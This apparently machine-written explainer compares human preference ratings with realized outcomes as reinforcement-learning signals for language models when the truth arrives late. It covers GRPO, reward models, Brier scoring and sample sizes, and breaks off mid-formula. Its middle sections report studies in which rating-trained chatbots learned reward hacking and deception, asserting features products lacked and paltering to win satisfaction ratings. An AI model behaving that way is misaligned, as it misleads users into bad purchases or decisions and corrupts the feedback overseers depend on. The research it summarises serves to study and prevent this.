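# Human Ratings or Realized Outcomes: Choosing a Training Signal When the Truth Arrives Late

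## What are the two training signals, and what changes when the answer comes late?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program produces an output, receives a score, and changes so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers apply it to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, after the models have learned to predict the next word across a very large body of text.

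A model can be trained on preference ratings or realized outcomes. A preference rating is a judgment by a person, or by a model standing in for one, of how good an output is or which of two outputs is better. A realized outcome is what happened after the output, such as whether an event occurred, a trade made money, or a disease turned out to be present. The choice matters little for a sum or a short piece of code, because a computer can check the answer at once. A forecast of next year's election can be rated within a minute, but its outcome isn't known until the votes are counted, so whoever trains the model has to decide what it should learn from in the meantime.

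### The training loop

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) introduces the loop with a thermostat that at first switches its heater on and off at random. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that links the room's temperature to the switch. Over many attempts, it shifts from random switching toward heating when the room is cold.

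With a language model, the policy is the model itself, seen as a rule that turns inputs into outputs. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The model writes several different answers to the same prompt, which it can do because it picks its words partly at random.
2. A scoring procedure gives each answer a reward. One number usually covers the whole answer, however long, and does not show which sentence earned it.
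3. The training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that answers with a high reward become more probable and answers with a low one less so.
4. The adjusted model goes on to the next prompts.

A popular algorithm for the third step is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It compares the answers to one prompt with each other and gives each a weight:

weight = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

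A positive weight makes similar answers more likely in future, and a negative weight makes them less likely. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gives the example of a hard question that the model answers wrongly 31 times and correctly once. With a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the right answer gets a weight of about +5.6 and each wrong one about −0.2, so one right answer changes the model a good deal. If all 32 answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

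### How opinions become a reward

People cannot grade every answer during training, since a run may go through thousands of batches. Developers instead collect a limited number of ratings beforehand and train a second model, the reward model, to predict how the same raters would judge a new output. The raters mostly compare answers. Lambert reports that for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had people rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36.

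A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model turns these pairs into scores. It assumes that every output has a hidden strength r, and that the better output wins a comparison often but not always:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability that A wins depends only on the difference between the two strengths. If they are equal, A wins half the time; if A is ahead by 1, it wins about 73% of the time, and if it is ahead by 2, about 88%. The reward model is trained on many pairs of outputs and the raters' choices between them. For each pair, the penalty is −log P(preferred output wins), which is small when the model already puts the preferred output well ahead and large when it has the order wrong. After training, the model can assign a number to a single new output, and that number serves as the reward in the loop.

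A language model with written instructions can replace the rater more cheaply, but it still produces a preference rating. In either case, the truth affects the reward only through the raters' judgments. The reward model will learn to distinguish good forecasts from bad ones if the raters can, but if they prefer forecasts that sound confident, it will learn that preference instead.

### How checkable results become a reward

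When a program can check the answer, training doesn't need a reward model. For example, a model asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20 gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. For computer code, the check is a set of unit tests, which run the code on inputs with known results. Some developers give a reward only if every test passes, while others give partial credit. Training with rewards like these is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

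Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a plain right-or-wrong reward rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer and punishes "I don't know" as much as an error. A model that maximizes this reward should always guess rather than express doubt. That may be tolerable for arithmetic, but not for forecasting an election, where the useful answer is a probability.

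### The timeline of a late answer

An event that has not happened yet will also have a checkable answer, but only later. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) extends verifiable rewards to forecasts by using the eventual outcomes as labels. This requires settling in advance what will count as the answer. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the task as a question about an event, with a criterion and a date for its resolution, which the forecaster must answer using only information from before the forecast. Resolution is the moment and the procedure by which an outcome becomes known and is recorded. The procedure can decide the result. For example, a share that gains 3% while the whole market gains 4% was a good purchase if the rule counts any gain, but a poor one if the rule requires beating the market.

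Between the output and its outcome lie two further events, the rating and the decision. Three invented cases show how they fall.

| Case | Output | Rating | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election | The model gives a candidate a 70% chance, six months before the vote | An analyst grades the forecast the same day | A reader acts on the forecast or ignores it | The official result, after six months |
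| Stock position | The model proposes buying a share and holding it for ten trading days | A portfolio manager grades the argument within the hour | The fund buys or declines | The return after ten trading days, less costs |
| Scan | The model puts the chance that a shadow on a lung scan is cancer at 30% | A radiologist reviews the reading the same day | The doctor orders a biopsy, a repeat scan or nothing | A tissue result within weeks, a cancer that appears years later, or no answer at all |

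All the ratings in the table are foresight ratings, which raters give before they know what happened. A rater who has already seen the real outcome, or a simulated one, gives a hindsight rating.

In some cases, the decision determines whether there is a result to observe. The tissue result exists only if the doctor orders the biopsy, but the election takes place whatever readers make of the forecast, and the exchange publishes the share price whether or not the fund buys.

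Delay also changes the training loop. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs the loop on a daily cycle. At 20:00 the model receives a batch of questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain two-degree range. It must search the web at least once before giving a probability. The system stores the searches, their results and the probability, and leaves the reward blank. At 20:30 the next day, it looks up the outcomes, fills in the rewards and only then updates the model. The system does not score a question if the source has not published a result or if it cannot match the result to the question.

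A one-day delay is mild. In the six months the election question takes to resolve, a developer could repeat this loop about 180 times with next-day questions. By then, the model due for the update may no longer be the one that made the forecast, which is awkward because algorithms such as GRPO train on outputs that the current model has just produced.

Levy explains that a developer can avoid the wait by using questions that have already resolved, provided the events came after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. The developer then has to keep any information from after the supposed forecast date away from the model. Any that gets through is called temporal leakage, and a model that benefits from it may only be reporting a known outcome when it appears to predict one.

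### Scoring a probability

Suppose the candidate with the 70% chance loses. The forecast may still have been a good one, since an event with a 30% chance should happen fairly often. The usual way to grade such forecasts goes back to Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau and to a paper of his on weather forecasts, Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. The Brier score, in the form now usual for yes-or-no events, is the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if not:

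Brier score = (p − o)²

A lower score is better. The 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the candidate wins and 0.49 if the candidate loses. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. To use the score as a reward, a developer negates it.

Now let q be the probability that the forecaster really believes. The score that the forecaster should expect from reporting p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

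The forecaster can change only p, and the first term of the second line is zero only when p equals q, so reporting q honestly gives the best (lowest) expected score. If the forecaster believes the probability is 70%, the expected score is 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 90%, and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

Some plausible scores reward exaggeration. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, without the square, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 from reporting 70% and 0.30 from reporting 100%. Statisticians call a score proper if reporting one's true belief gives the best expected result. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a score as strictly proper if no other report does equally well. The Brier score is strictly proper. So is the logarithmic score, which penalizes a forecaster by the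 negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. That penalty is infinite for a forecaster who was certain and wrong.

The other term, q(1 − q), remains even when the forecast is perfect. It reflects outcome noise, the part of a realized outcome that no forecaster or decision-maker could have foreseen. In Levy's example of a die, the right forecast for a six is 1/6, and over many throws no other forecast scores better. But on a throw that comes up six, a forecast of 100% earns the highest reward.

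In GRPO, all the forecasts in a group are scored against the same single outcome. Suppose the model gives four forecasts for the election, of 20%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and the candidate wins. With the negative Brier score as the reward, the weights are about −1.6, 0.0, +0.6 and +1.0. The update pushes the model toward 90%, even if the true chance was 50%. If the candidate had lost, the 20% forecast would have received the highest weight. These pushes begin to cancel and leave the model near the right probabilities only across many questions.

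Measuring calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, also takes many questions. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance happen. The common measure, expected calibration error, sorts forecasts into bins by stated probability (often ten bins), takes the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that occurred, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of forecasts in it. Someone who forecasts the long-run frequency of rain every day will be well calibrated but won't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella today. A good forecaster also moves away from the average when the evidence allows it, and the Brier score rewards both this and calibration.

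The stock position needs a different reward because a fund aims to make money. Xu and colleagues note that people in finance judge systems by their returns as well as by forecast scores. They also warn that a poorly calibrated probability, a late warning and a losing trade are different kinds of failure, and that no single measure of error can put them on the same scale.

### Where the signals differ

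Any reward is a proxy for what its designers want, and training exploits the differences between the two. Reward hacking is raising the measured reward without achieving what the designers meant it to measure. Lambert's examples are models that write long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and models that repeat rare words because a quirk of the reward model favors them. A common defense is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model's outputs move away from those of the starting model. This slows reward hacking but does not eliminate it.

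Ratings and outcomes leave different gaps, and five properties describe them: bias, noise, delay, coverage and openness to manipulation.

Bias is systematic error that remains however much data a developer collects. If most analysts find a confident forecast more convincing than a cautious one, ten thousand more ratings will only measure that preference more precisely. The election result is unaffected by that preference, but outcomes can still mislead when the recorded result is not quite the one that matters. For example, a share's gain over ten days is weak evidence of how it will perform over the next ten years, and finding a tumor does not necessarily lengthen the patient's life.

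Noise is random scatter around the right value. When raters disagree, a developer can reduce the noise by asking more people about the same output and averaging their ratings. An event such as an election happens only once, so the only way to reduce noise in outcomes is to collect more cases and wait for the outcome of each one.

Ratings largely avoid this delay. They arrive within minutes or hours in all three cases, while the outcome takes ten trading days for the stock, six months for the election and possibly years for the scan.

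Coverage is the share of cases that ever get an outcome. A rater can grade any output, and share prices and election results are almost always available too. But the scan has a tissue result only if a doctor thought the shadow was worth a biopsy. The patients without a result are not a random sample, because most of them had scans that looked harmless to a doctor.

Openness to manipulation is how easily the model, or anyone else with a stake in the score, can move the signal without doing the job better. Ratings can be manipulated because the rater sees only the output, and the model controls every word of it. The wording of a forecast can't change an election result once the votes are in. But some outcomes can be influenced. A large enough purchase can raise the price of a share the model recommended, and a forecast that many people act on can help cause or prevent the event it predicts.

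## How well do ratings given before the outcome predict it?

Every foresight rating of a forecast or a piece of advice includes a prediction by the rater. An analyst who grades an election forecast has some idea of who will win, and a shopper who rates a chatbot's recommendation on the spot is guessing how the product will turn out. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that human preferences generally involve such predictions, with people judging an unfinished piece of reasoning by imagining where it will lead. This causes trouble in training because the rater makes the prediction after reading the model's output, which can change the prediction.

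### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied the problem in chatbots that advise consumers. RLHS stands for Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, their method of showing raters the likely consequences before they rate. They define the user's utility as the sum of everything the user gains or loses after the conversation, with less weight on what comes later:

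U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r is the gain or loss at each step and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The foresight value of a conversation is the utility expected given the user's beliefs when it ends. The hindsight value is the utility expected under a world model, which predicts what happens next. The world model receives the user's decision but not the chatbot's claims.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and a suitable set is worth +1 to them and an unsuitable one −1. After talking to the chatbot, they are 95% sure that the cheapest set has 8K, so the foresight value of buying it is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If only half of such sets have 8K, the hindsight value is 0. A more enthusiastic description can raise the shopper's confidence to 99%, and the rating with it, but it can't change how many sets have 8K. The world model's estimate of that share may also be wrong, but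 the chatbot's words don't affect the error, so training doesn't reward the chatbot for increasing it.

How far ahead does the rater need to look? If hindsight stops after N steps, the estimated difference in utility between two chatbots is off by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is 18 for N = 0 (rating at the end of the conversation), about 2.2 for N = 20 and about 0.09 for N = 50. To extend this result to ratings, Liang and colleagues assume a rater who compares known outcomes by their true value to the user, with only the random errors of the Bradley-Terry model. Real raters who know the outcome depart from this assumption in ways described below.

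### The shopping, restaurant and course tasks

Liang and colleagues built three settings, in which a chatbot helps a customer choose a product, a restaurant or an online course. Each conversation concerns three options, each with a price and eight features. A feature can be present, absent or unspecified, and only the chatbot has the list of features. The customer has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and may also want the lowest price. At the end, the customer chooses one option or none.

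The true utility of the choice is

- 0 if the customer chooses nothing;
- −1 if the chosen option fails the requirement;
- otherwise, the lowest price of any option that meets the requirement, divided by the price paid.

If two televisions have 8K and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the first scores 1 and buying the second about 0.77.

The ratings used for training came from a large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, rather than from people. The model played the customer, made the buying decision and then picked the more satisfactory of two stores' chatbots. In the foresight condition, it did so straight after the conversation. In the main hindsight condition, which Liang and colleagues call partial hindsight, it was first told whether the item it had bought met the requirement. They compared the simulated rater with people in ten scenarios, each judged by 30 participants. The simulated rater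 agreed with the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, though, and a rater that agreed with the majority only three times in four would still match it in all ten about 6% of the time.

The trained chatbots were small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. During training on foresight ratings, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. Llama-2-7B ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, and an average true utility of −0.71. Only a purchase that fails the requirement scores below zero, so at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something unsuitable. With partial hindsight, the same model ended with a satisfaction of 0.41 and a utility of +0.18. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large world model with the small chatbot's own model, which simulated outcomes less accurately, utility was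 still +0.12. This fits their argument that the simulation's independence from the chatbot's claims matters more than its accuracy.

Ratings given with partial hindsight can also miss a false claim, because the rater learns only about the item that was bought. In one conversation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot said that only the $950 one did. The customer bought it, found the racks and had no reason to complain, because they never learned that the cheaper model had them too.

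In a separate test of the finished models, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people online, gave each of them one shopping scenario, and randomly assigned them to a version of Llama-3-8B trained on either foresight ratings or partial hindsight. Participants rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the service again, and decided whether to keep or return the item.

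| Training signal | Rating before the result (1–5) | Rating after the result (1–5) | True utility | Returned the item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Participants' first ratings were nearly the same for the two chatbots, although one led many more people to the wrong product. Liang and colleagues found that the first rating correlated with true utility among people who used the hindsight-trained chatbot, but found no significant correlation among those who used the foresight-trained one. A rating's predictive value can therefore disappear once a model has trained on ratings of that kind, and a developer who checks raters' accuracy before training may get a result that no longer holds afterwards.

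The purchases in this test were imaginary, and the session took about five minutes. The difference between the chatbots is still large, and it concerns a fact any buyer would discover on opening the box.

### What the chatbots learned to claim

*Machine Bullshit*, a second paper by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), examined what the foresight-trained chatbots told their customers. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of bullshit, which is speech produced without regard to whether it is true. The researchers altered the chatbot's information about the cheapest item in 1,200 shopping scenarios, so that the feature the customer wanted was present, unspecified or absent. The table gives the share of conversations in which Llama-3-8B claimed that the item had the feature.

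| Chatbot's information | Before training on ratings | After |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Over the same training, the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction score rose to more than 80%.

Training mostly loosened the link between the information the model had and the claims it made, rather than causing the model to lose that information. Liang and colleagues also asked the model the question in multiple-choice form and used the probability it assigned to each answer to measure its belief. They then computed an index, 1 minus the absolute correlation between belief and claim, which is 0 when claims follow beliefs exactly and 1 when the two are unrelated. The index rose by 0.285 after training.

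Some of the damage came from *paltering*, which means misleading someone with literally true statements, as when an adviser praises a fund's past returns and leaves out its risks. Before training, paltering was associated with a drop of 0.49 in the buyer's utility. After training, the drop was 0.89, larger than the drop associated with unsupported claims. The exact figures for paltering deserve some caution, because a language model labeled the statements, and people who tried the same task agreed with each other only slightly more than chance. The table above relies on a simpler judgment of whether the chatbot said the feature was there.

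A year earlier, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported similar results from experiments with human evaluators. Participants had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the models were no better at the tasks, but participants accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming problems. The participants lacked only the time to work out the correct answers, whereas raters judging a future outcome can't check it however long they take.

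### Immediate ratings and later well-being

The results of personal advice are less definite than whether a television has 8K resolution, but several trials have followed people for days or weeks after they talked to a chatbot.

Measurements taken right after a conversation tend to be favorable. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) compared short chatbot conversations with journaling about the same topics and found that the conversations raised people's happiness in the moment.

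The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, studied outcomes over a longer period in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). It had 2,302 people in the UK talk for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, then one of the most popular chatbot models. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. Their well-being was slightly lower than the control group's immediately after the conversation, but no different at the follow-up.

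The follow-up also asked whether the advice had made participants feel better. People who had followed it answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who had not. But the gap was almost the same in the control group, who had discussed hobbies (0.98 points), as among those who had discussed a problem (1.00 points). People who feel better after taking advice can't observe how they would have felt without it, so even when they rate it weeks later, they may credit it with an improvement that had other causes.

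The trial covered one conversation per person in a general population, and a filter removed potentially harmful replies. It measured mood and well-being but did not check whether the advice, on careers for example, was correct. GPT-4o is a general-purpose model, so the result may not hold for programs designed to improve well-being, such as the app that *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested with US college students in a six-week randomized trial.

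People's ratings of a chatbot change with repeated use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. By adjusting the model's internal activity, they made some versions act warm and eager for a relationship and others cool and formal. In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people tired of the warm versions and partly because they came to like the cool ones. The warm versions brought no measurable gain in emotional or social health over the month, but people who used them were sadder when the conversations ended. Kirk and colleagues conclude that training on short-term preferences, as is typical, overestimates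 people's long-term approval of such behavior.

Participants' ratings of the chatbot's helpfulness did not drift in this way. The warm versions had no advantage on this measure at the start or later. Developers may therefore get a more stable answer by asking "Was this useful?" than by asking "Did you enjoy this?", although neither question measures a change in health.

In a Google DeepMind trial, 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026, *Tailored to you*). Repeated exposure changed how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed more than personalization did, an effect that a rating from the first day would have missed.

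Data from ordinary use suggest that approval can even rise with the risk of harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain work. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's view of reality or take over the user's moral judgments or personal decisions. Severe cases were rare. Severe distortion of reality, for example, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received more thumbs-up than the baseline. This is a correlation among people who chose to leave feedback, and a language model classified the conversations. The higher approval could reflect a genuine wish to hand over a decision, but the thumbs-up alone would not let a reward model separate that wish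 from a mistake.

### Why confident wording wins

A confident tone raises expectations without improving the result, and reward models give it higher scores. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested several reward models by starting some answers with an expression of uncertainty. A good reward model should rank direct correct answers highest, followed by hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers, and direct wrong answers. All the models scored wrong answers significantly higher when they were direct than when they were hedged. When the correct answer was the hedged one, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

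These models learned from human choices, and people do react to hedges. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), people worked on a task with an AI partner. When the experimenters placed hedges on exactly the messages that were wrong, acceptance of those messages fell from 59% to 34% and acceptance of correct ones hardly changed, as should happen when hedges work. When the AI partner instead placed hedges according to its own measured uncertainty, it hedged 29 wrong messages and 13 correct ones. People's estimate of how likely those 13 were to be correct dropped from 81.9 to 59.3 out of 100.

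So an honest model with imperfect knowledge of its own errors gets lower ratings when it hedges, even if its answer is right. Raters have some reason to mark hedged answers down. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that answers which models hedged unprompted were wrong 64.0% of the time, against 40.2% for the rest. But 75.3% of all wrong answers had no hedge. Wording alone separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Tone is therefore a weak clue for raters, and training on their ratings weakens it further by teaching the model to drop its hedges.

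A forecaster who reports a 90% probability but believes it is 70% gets a worse expected Brier score, yet gets a better rating if analysts find 90% more impressive.

### How well calibrated are experts?

Better raters help when the facts are already known. An expert is harder to fool about them, and for the shopping task a rater with the product sheet would be enough. But to rate a forecast, even an expert has to predict the outcome.

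The best-known test of political experts is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). It compared more than 80,000 probability forecasts with what happened. The forecasts came from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. About 15% of the events they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not. Overall, their forecasts were about as accurate as giving every possibility the same probability, and less accurate than simple statistical extrapolations. Experts who appeared often in the media were, if anything, less accurate than those who were less well known. Audiences were making their own foresight ratings when they chose whom to listen to, and those ratings seem to have been poor predictors of accuracy.

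Physicians show similar errors. Morgan and colleagues asked 553 US practitioners how likely certain diseases were in patients described to them (*Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, 2021). After a positive mammogram, the median estimate of the chance of breast cancer was 50%, but the evidence supported 3% to 9%. Christakis and Lamont compared doctors' predictions for 468 hospice patients with how long the patients lived (*Extent and Determinants of Error in Doctors' Prognoses in Terminally Ill Patients*, 2000). Only 20% of the predictions were within a third of the actual survival time, and 63% were too optimistic. Doctors who had known the patient longer made less accurate predictions. Studies that start from patient outcomes have found errors in physicians' decisions as well as their estimates.

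Other professionals are very well calibrated. Murphy and Winkler reported in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977) that when US weather forecasters of the 1970s gave a 70% chance of rain, it rained on about 70% of those days. Daniel Kahneman, who had spent his career studying errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who had studied the successful intuitions of firefighters and nurses, examined why some experts judge better than others in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They agreed that an expert's intuition should be trusted only if the environment contains stable cues to what will happen and the expert has had a real chance to learn them, through long practice with quick and clear feedback. They also agreed that an expert's confidence does not prove that either condition holds.

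A weather forecaster, who sees a new result every day, meets both conditions, but the raters in the three cases from the previous section mostly do not. An election analyst sees a national vote only every few years, and each vote differs from the last in ways nobody can isolate. A portfolio manager gets results quickly, but a ten-day return is mostly noise. The radiologist is in the best position because shadows on a scan have a stable relation to cancer, but gets feedback only on patients who had a biopsy or came back ill.

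Expert ratings are most trustworthy where outcomes come quickly and clearly, but there a developer could use the outcomes directly. Developers need ratings when outcomes are late and noisy, which also prevents raters from learning to give good ones. The exceptions are tasks where an expert can apply a skill learned on cases with fast outcomes. For instance, a radiologist who has followed up thousands of biopsies can judge a new scan whose outcome won't be known for years.

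### Rating after the fact

One remedy is to ask for ratings in hindsight, after the outcome has occurred or been simulated. This worked well in the shopping task, but that task involved almost no luck. Whether a television has 8K is a fixed fact, so a disappointed buyer had nearly always received bad advice. In forecasting, investment and medicine, good advice often leads to bad outcomes, and people are poor at allowing for this.

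Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the result adds nothing to what the decision-maker could have known. Baron and Hershey demonstrated it in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one of their cases, a surgeon decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and probably lengthen his life, but 8% of such patients die from it. Some participants read that the operation succeeded and others that the man died. Everyone had the same information about the decision, but participants rated it higher when the patient lived. Many also said, when asked, that the outcome should not affect the judgment.

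The harm to training depends on how raters respond to luck. If they reward good luck as much as they punish bad luck, in proportion to what is at stake, their errors cancel over many cases, as outcome noise does. But suppose a rater scores the advice to operate +1 when the patient lives and −15 when the patient dies. With an 8% death rate, the average rating is 0.92 − 1.20 = −0.28, and the model learns to advise against an operation that may well be right for most patients. A rater's anger at a death may not match the weight patients give to the risk of dying.

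Hindsight bias is a different error, in which people who know an outcome overestimate how foreseeable it was. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave participants a description of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings. People who did not know the ending gave a British victory a probability of about one third. People who had read that the British won, and then estimated how likely this had looked beforehand, put it at more than one half. They were largely unaware that knowing the outcome had influenced them. Someone rating the 70% election forecast in hindsight is likely to make the same mistake. If the candidate loses, the warning signs will seem obvious and a reasonable forecast will seem careless.

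Kim and colleagues take a more hopeful view of raters. They argue that people naturally compare a decision with what else could have happened and may prefer a sound choice to a lucky one with a higher payoff. Whether raters judge the decision or its result may depend on how the developer asks. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, had people compare short routes in a simple driving game. In one example, a vehicle enters a tunnel that may lead to a good place or to a collision with a sheep. A rater can prefer the route with the better result or the one with the better decisions. Showing raters the relevant quantities, training them, and rewording the question each moved their choices toward the intended standard in at least some settings. The training did not always carry over to a new task, perhaps because it was tiring.

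Ratings given after the outcome also fail when the rater never notices the harm. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which users had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by the chatbot, and many of those users regretted it at once. In about 50 other cases, users had come to believe distorted accounts of reality and acted on them. Most of these users said they still believed the accounts, so a later thumbs-up from them would show that the deception had worked.

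When the outcome is a number and a rule can score it, asking a person to rate the forecast afterwards mainly adds error, since the Brier score of a failed 70% forecast is the same whoever calculates it. Hindsight ratings are more useful when no formula can turn the result into a score, as when someone has to say whether a purchase, a treatment or a new job suited them. If the quality of the reasoning also matters, a developer can have it judged before the result is known, or by someone who never learns the result.

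### What ratings capture and outcomes omit

Defenders of ratings can reply that outcomes leave out much of what makes an answer good. In the shopping experiment, the satisfaction scale that Liang and colleagues gave their simulated rater covers clarity, relevance and thoroughness, while their utility formula counts only the purchase. A chatbot that replied only "Buy C" would get full utility whenever C was the cheapest suitable product. So would one that made up a feature the product happened to have.

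A plain right-or-wrong reward can also discourage honesty, because it favors a guess over "I don't know". *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) changes the reward to +1 for a correct answer, 0 for admitting ignorance and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance only if the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for λ = 1 and about 99% for λ = 100. This fixes part of the problem with using outcomes alone, but somebody still has to choose λ by judging how bad a wrong answer would be, which can't be learned from a list of correct answers.

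The reply is stronger for clarity than for honesty, because raters can judge clarity from the output, while honesty depends on facts outside it. If the intended readers find an explanation confusing, it is confusing, and no later event will show otherwise. But the simulated customers' rating scale also included accuracy, and they still gave almost perfect satisfaction ratings to a chatbot that sent most of them to an unsuitable product. A developer can therefore rely on raters, or on a rubric reward with written criteria, to tell whether a forecast is readable and explains its reasons, but neither can establish from the text alone that 70% was the right probability.

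## How many outcomes does it take to learn more than a biased rating tells?

Outcomes can show whether 70% was the right probability, but a single outcome shows very little. Suppose a developer wants to find out which of two forecasters is better on a series of questions where the true chance is always 0.7. Forecaster A always says 0.7 and forecaster B always says 0.6. The table gives their Brier scores (lower is better).

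| Outcome | Chance | A's score | B's score | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.16 | +0.07 |
| The event does not happen | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.36 | −0.13 |

B gets the better score on 30% of the questions. A's average lead is

0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01

The two possible leads are 0.20 apart, so the lead has a standard deviation of 0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.092 from question to question, about nine times its average. Averaging over n independent questions divides this spread by √n, which gives the standard error. Statisticians commonly treat a difference as real once it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A's expected lead reaches that size when

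n = (1.96 × 0.092 / 0.01)² ≈ 320

After 100 questions, B would still be ahead about 12% of the time. With 320 questions, there is only about a 50% chance of passing the threshold, because the measured lead falls short of its expected value about half the time. An 80% chance takes about 660 questions.

The number depends on how far apart the forecasters are. If one forecaster gives the true chance q and the other is off by δ, the expected lead is δ² and its standard deviation is 2δ√(q(1 − q)), so halving δ quadruples the number of questions needed. If B said 0.65, the developer would need about 1,300 questions, and if B said 0.5, about 80. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, derives a rule of thumb for prediction tournaments like the football ones at the University of York. After N questions, the standard error of the average lead is at most δ/√N. For forecasts 0.1 apart and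 100 questions, a lead must exceed 0.02 to be good evidence of skill, which is twice A's expected lead.

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) gives a similar calculation for AI agents that compete with a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. An agent whose Brier score is better than the market's by 0.02 needs about 350 resolved predictions for an 80% chance of showing that advantage. Showing an advantage of 0.01 takes about four times as many. Trading profits vary more, so showing an advantage in them can take years.

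These numbers assume that A and B answer the same questions and that the developer compares them question by question, as *AIA Forecaster* (2025) does with its Brier scores. This removes much of the luck from the comparison, because an unlikely outcome worsens both scores. If A and B answered separate sets of questions, each would need about 1,600 questions.

Real comparisons often use fewer outcomes than this. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) tested whether language models forecast better after seeing each other's reasoning, using the 202 questions available from a tournament. Deliberation improved the average logarithmic score by 0.020 when different models shared the same information, and by 0.022 when each model held different information. Only the first improvement was statistically significant, because the change in score varied twice as much from question to question in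 the second case.

### The crossover between bias and noise

Ratings of the same two forecasters could arrive in an afternoon. Suppose that the raters judge the gap between A and B with a bias of b. Mean squared error, the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth, puts the two signals on one scale. It equals the squared bias plus the variance. With many ratings the variance is close to zero and the error is b². Outcomes have no bias here, and their error is 0.092²/n. Outcomes are therefore more accurate once

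n > (0.092 / b)²

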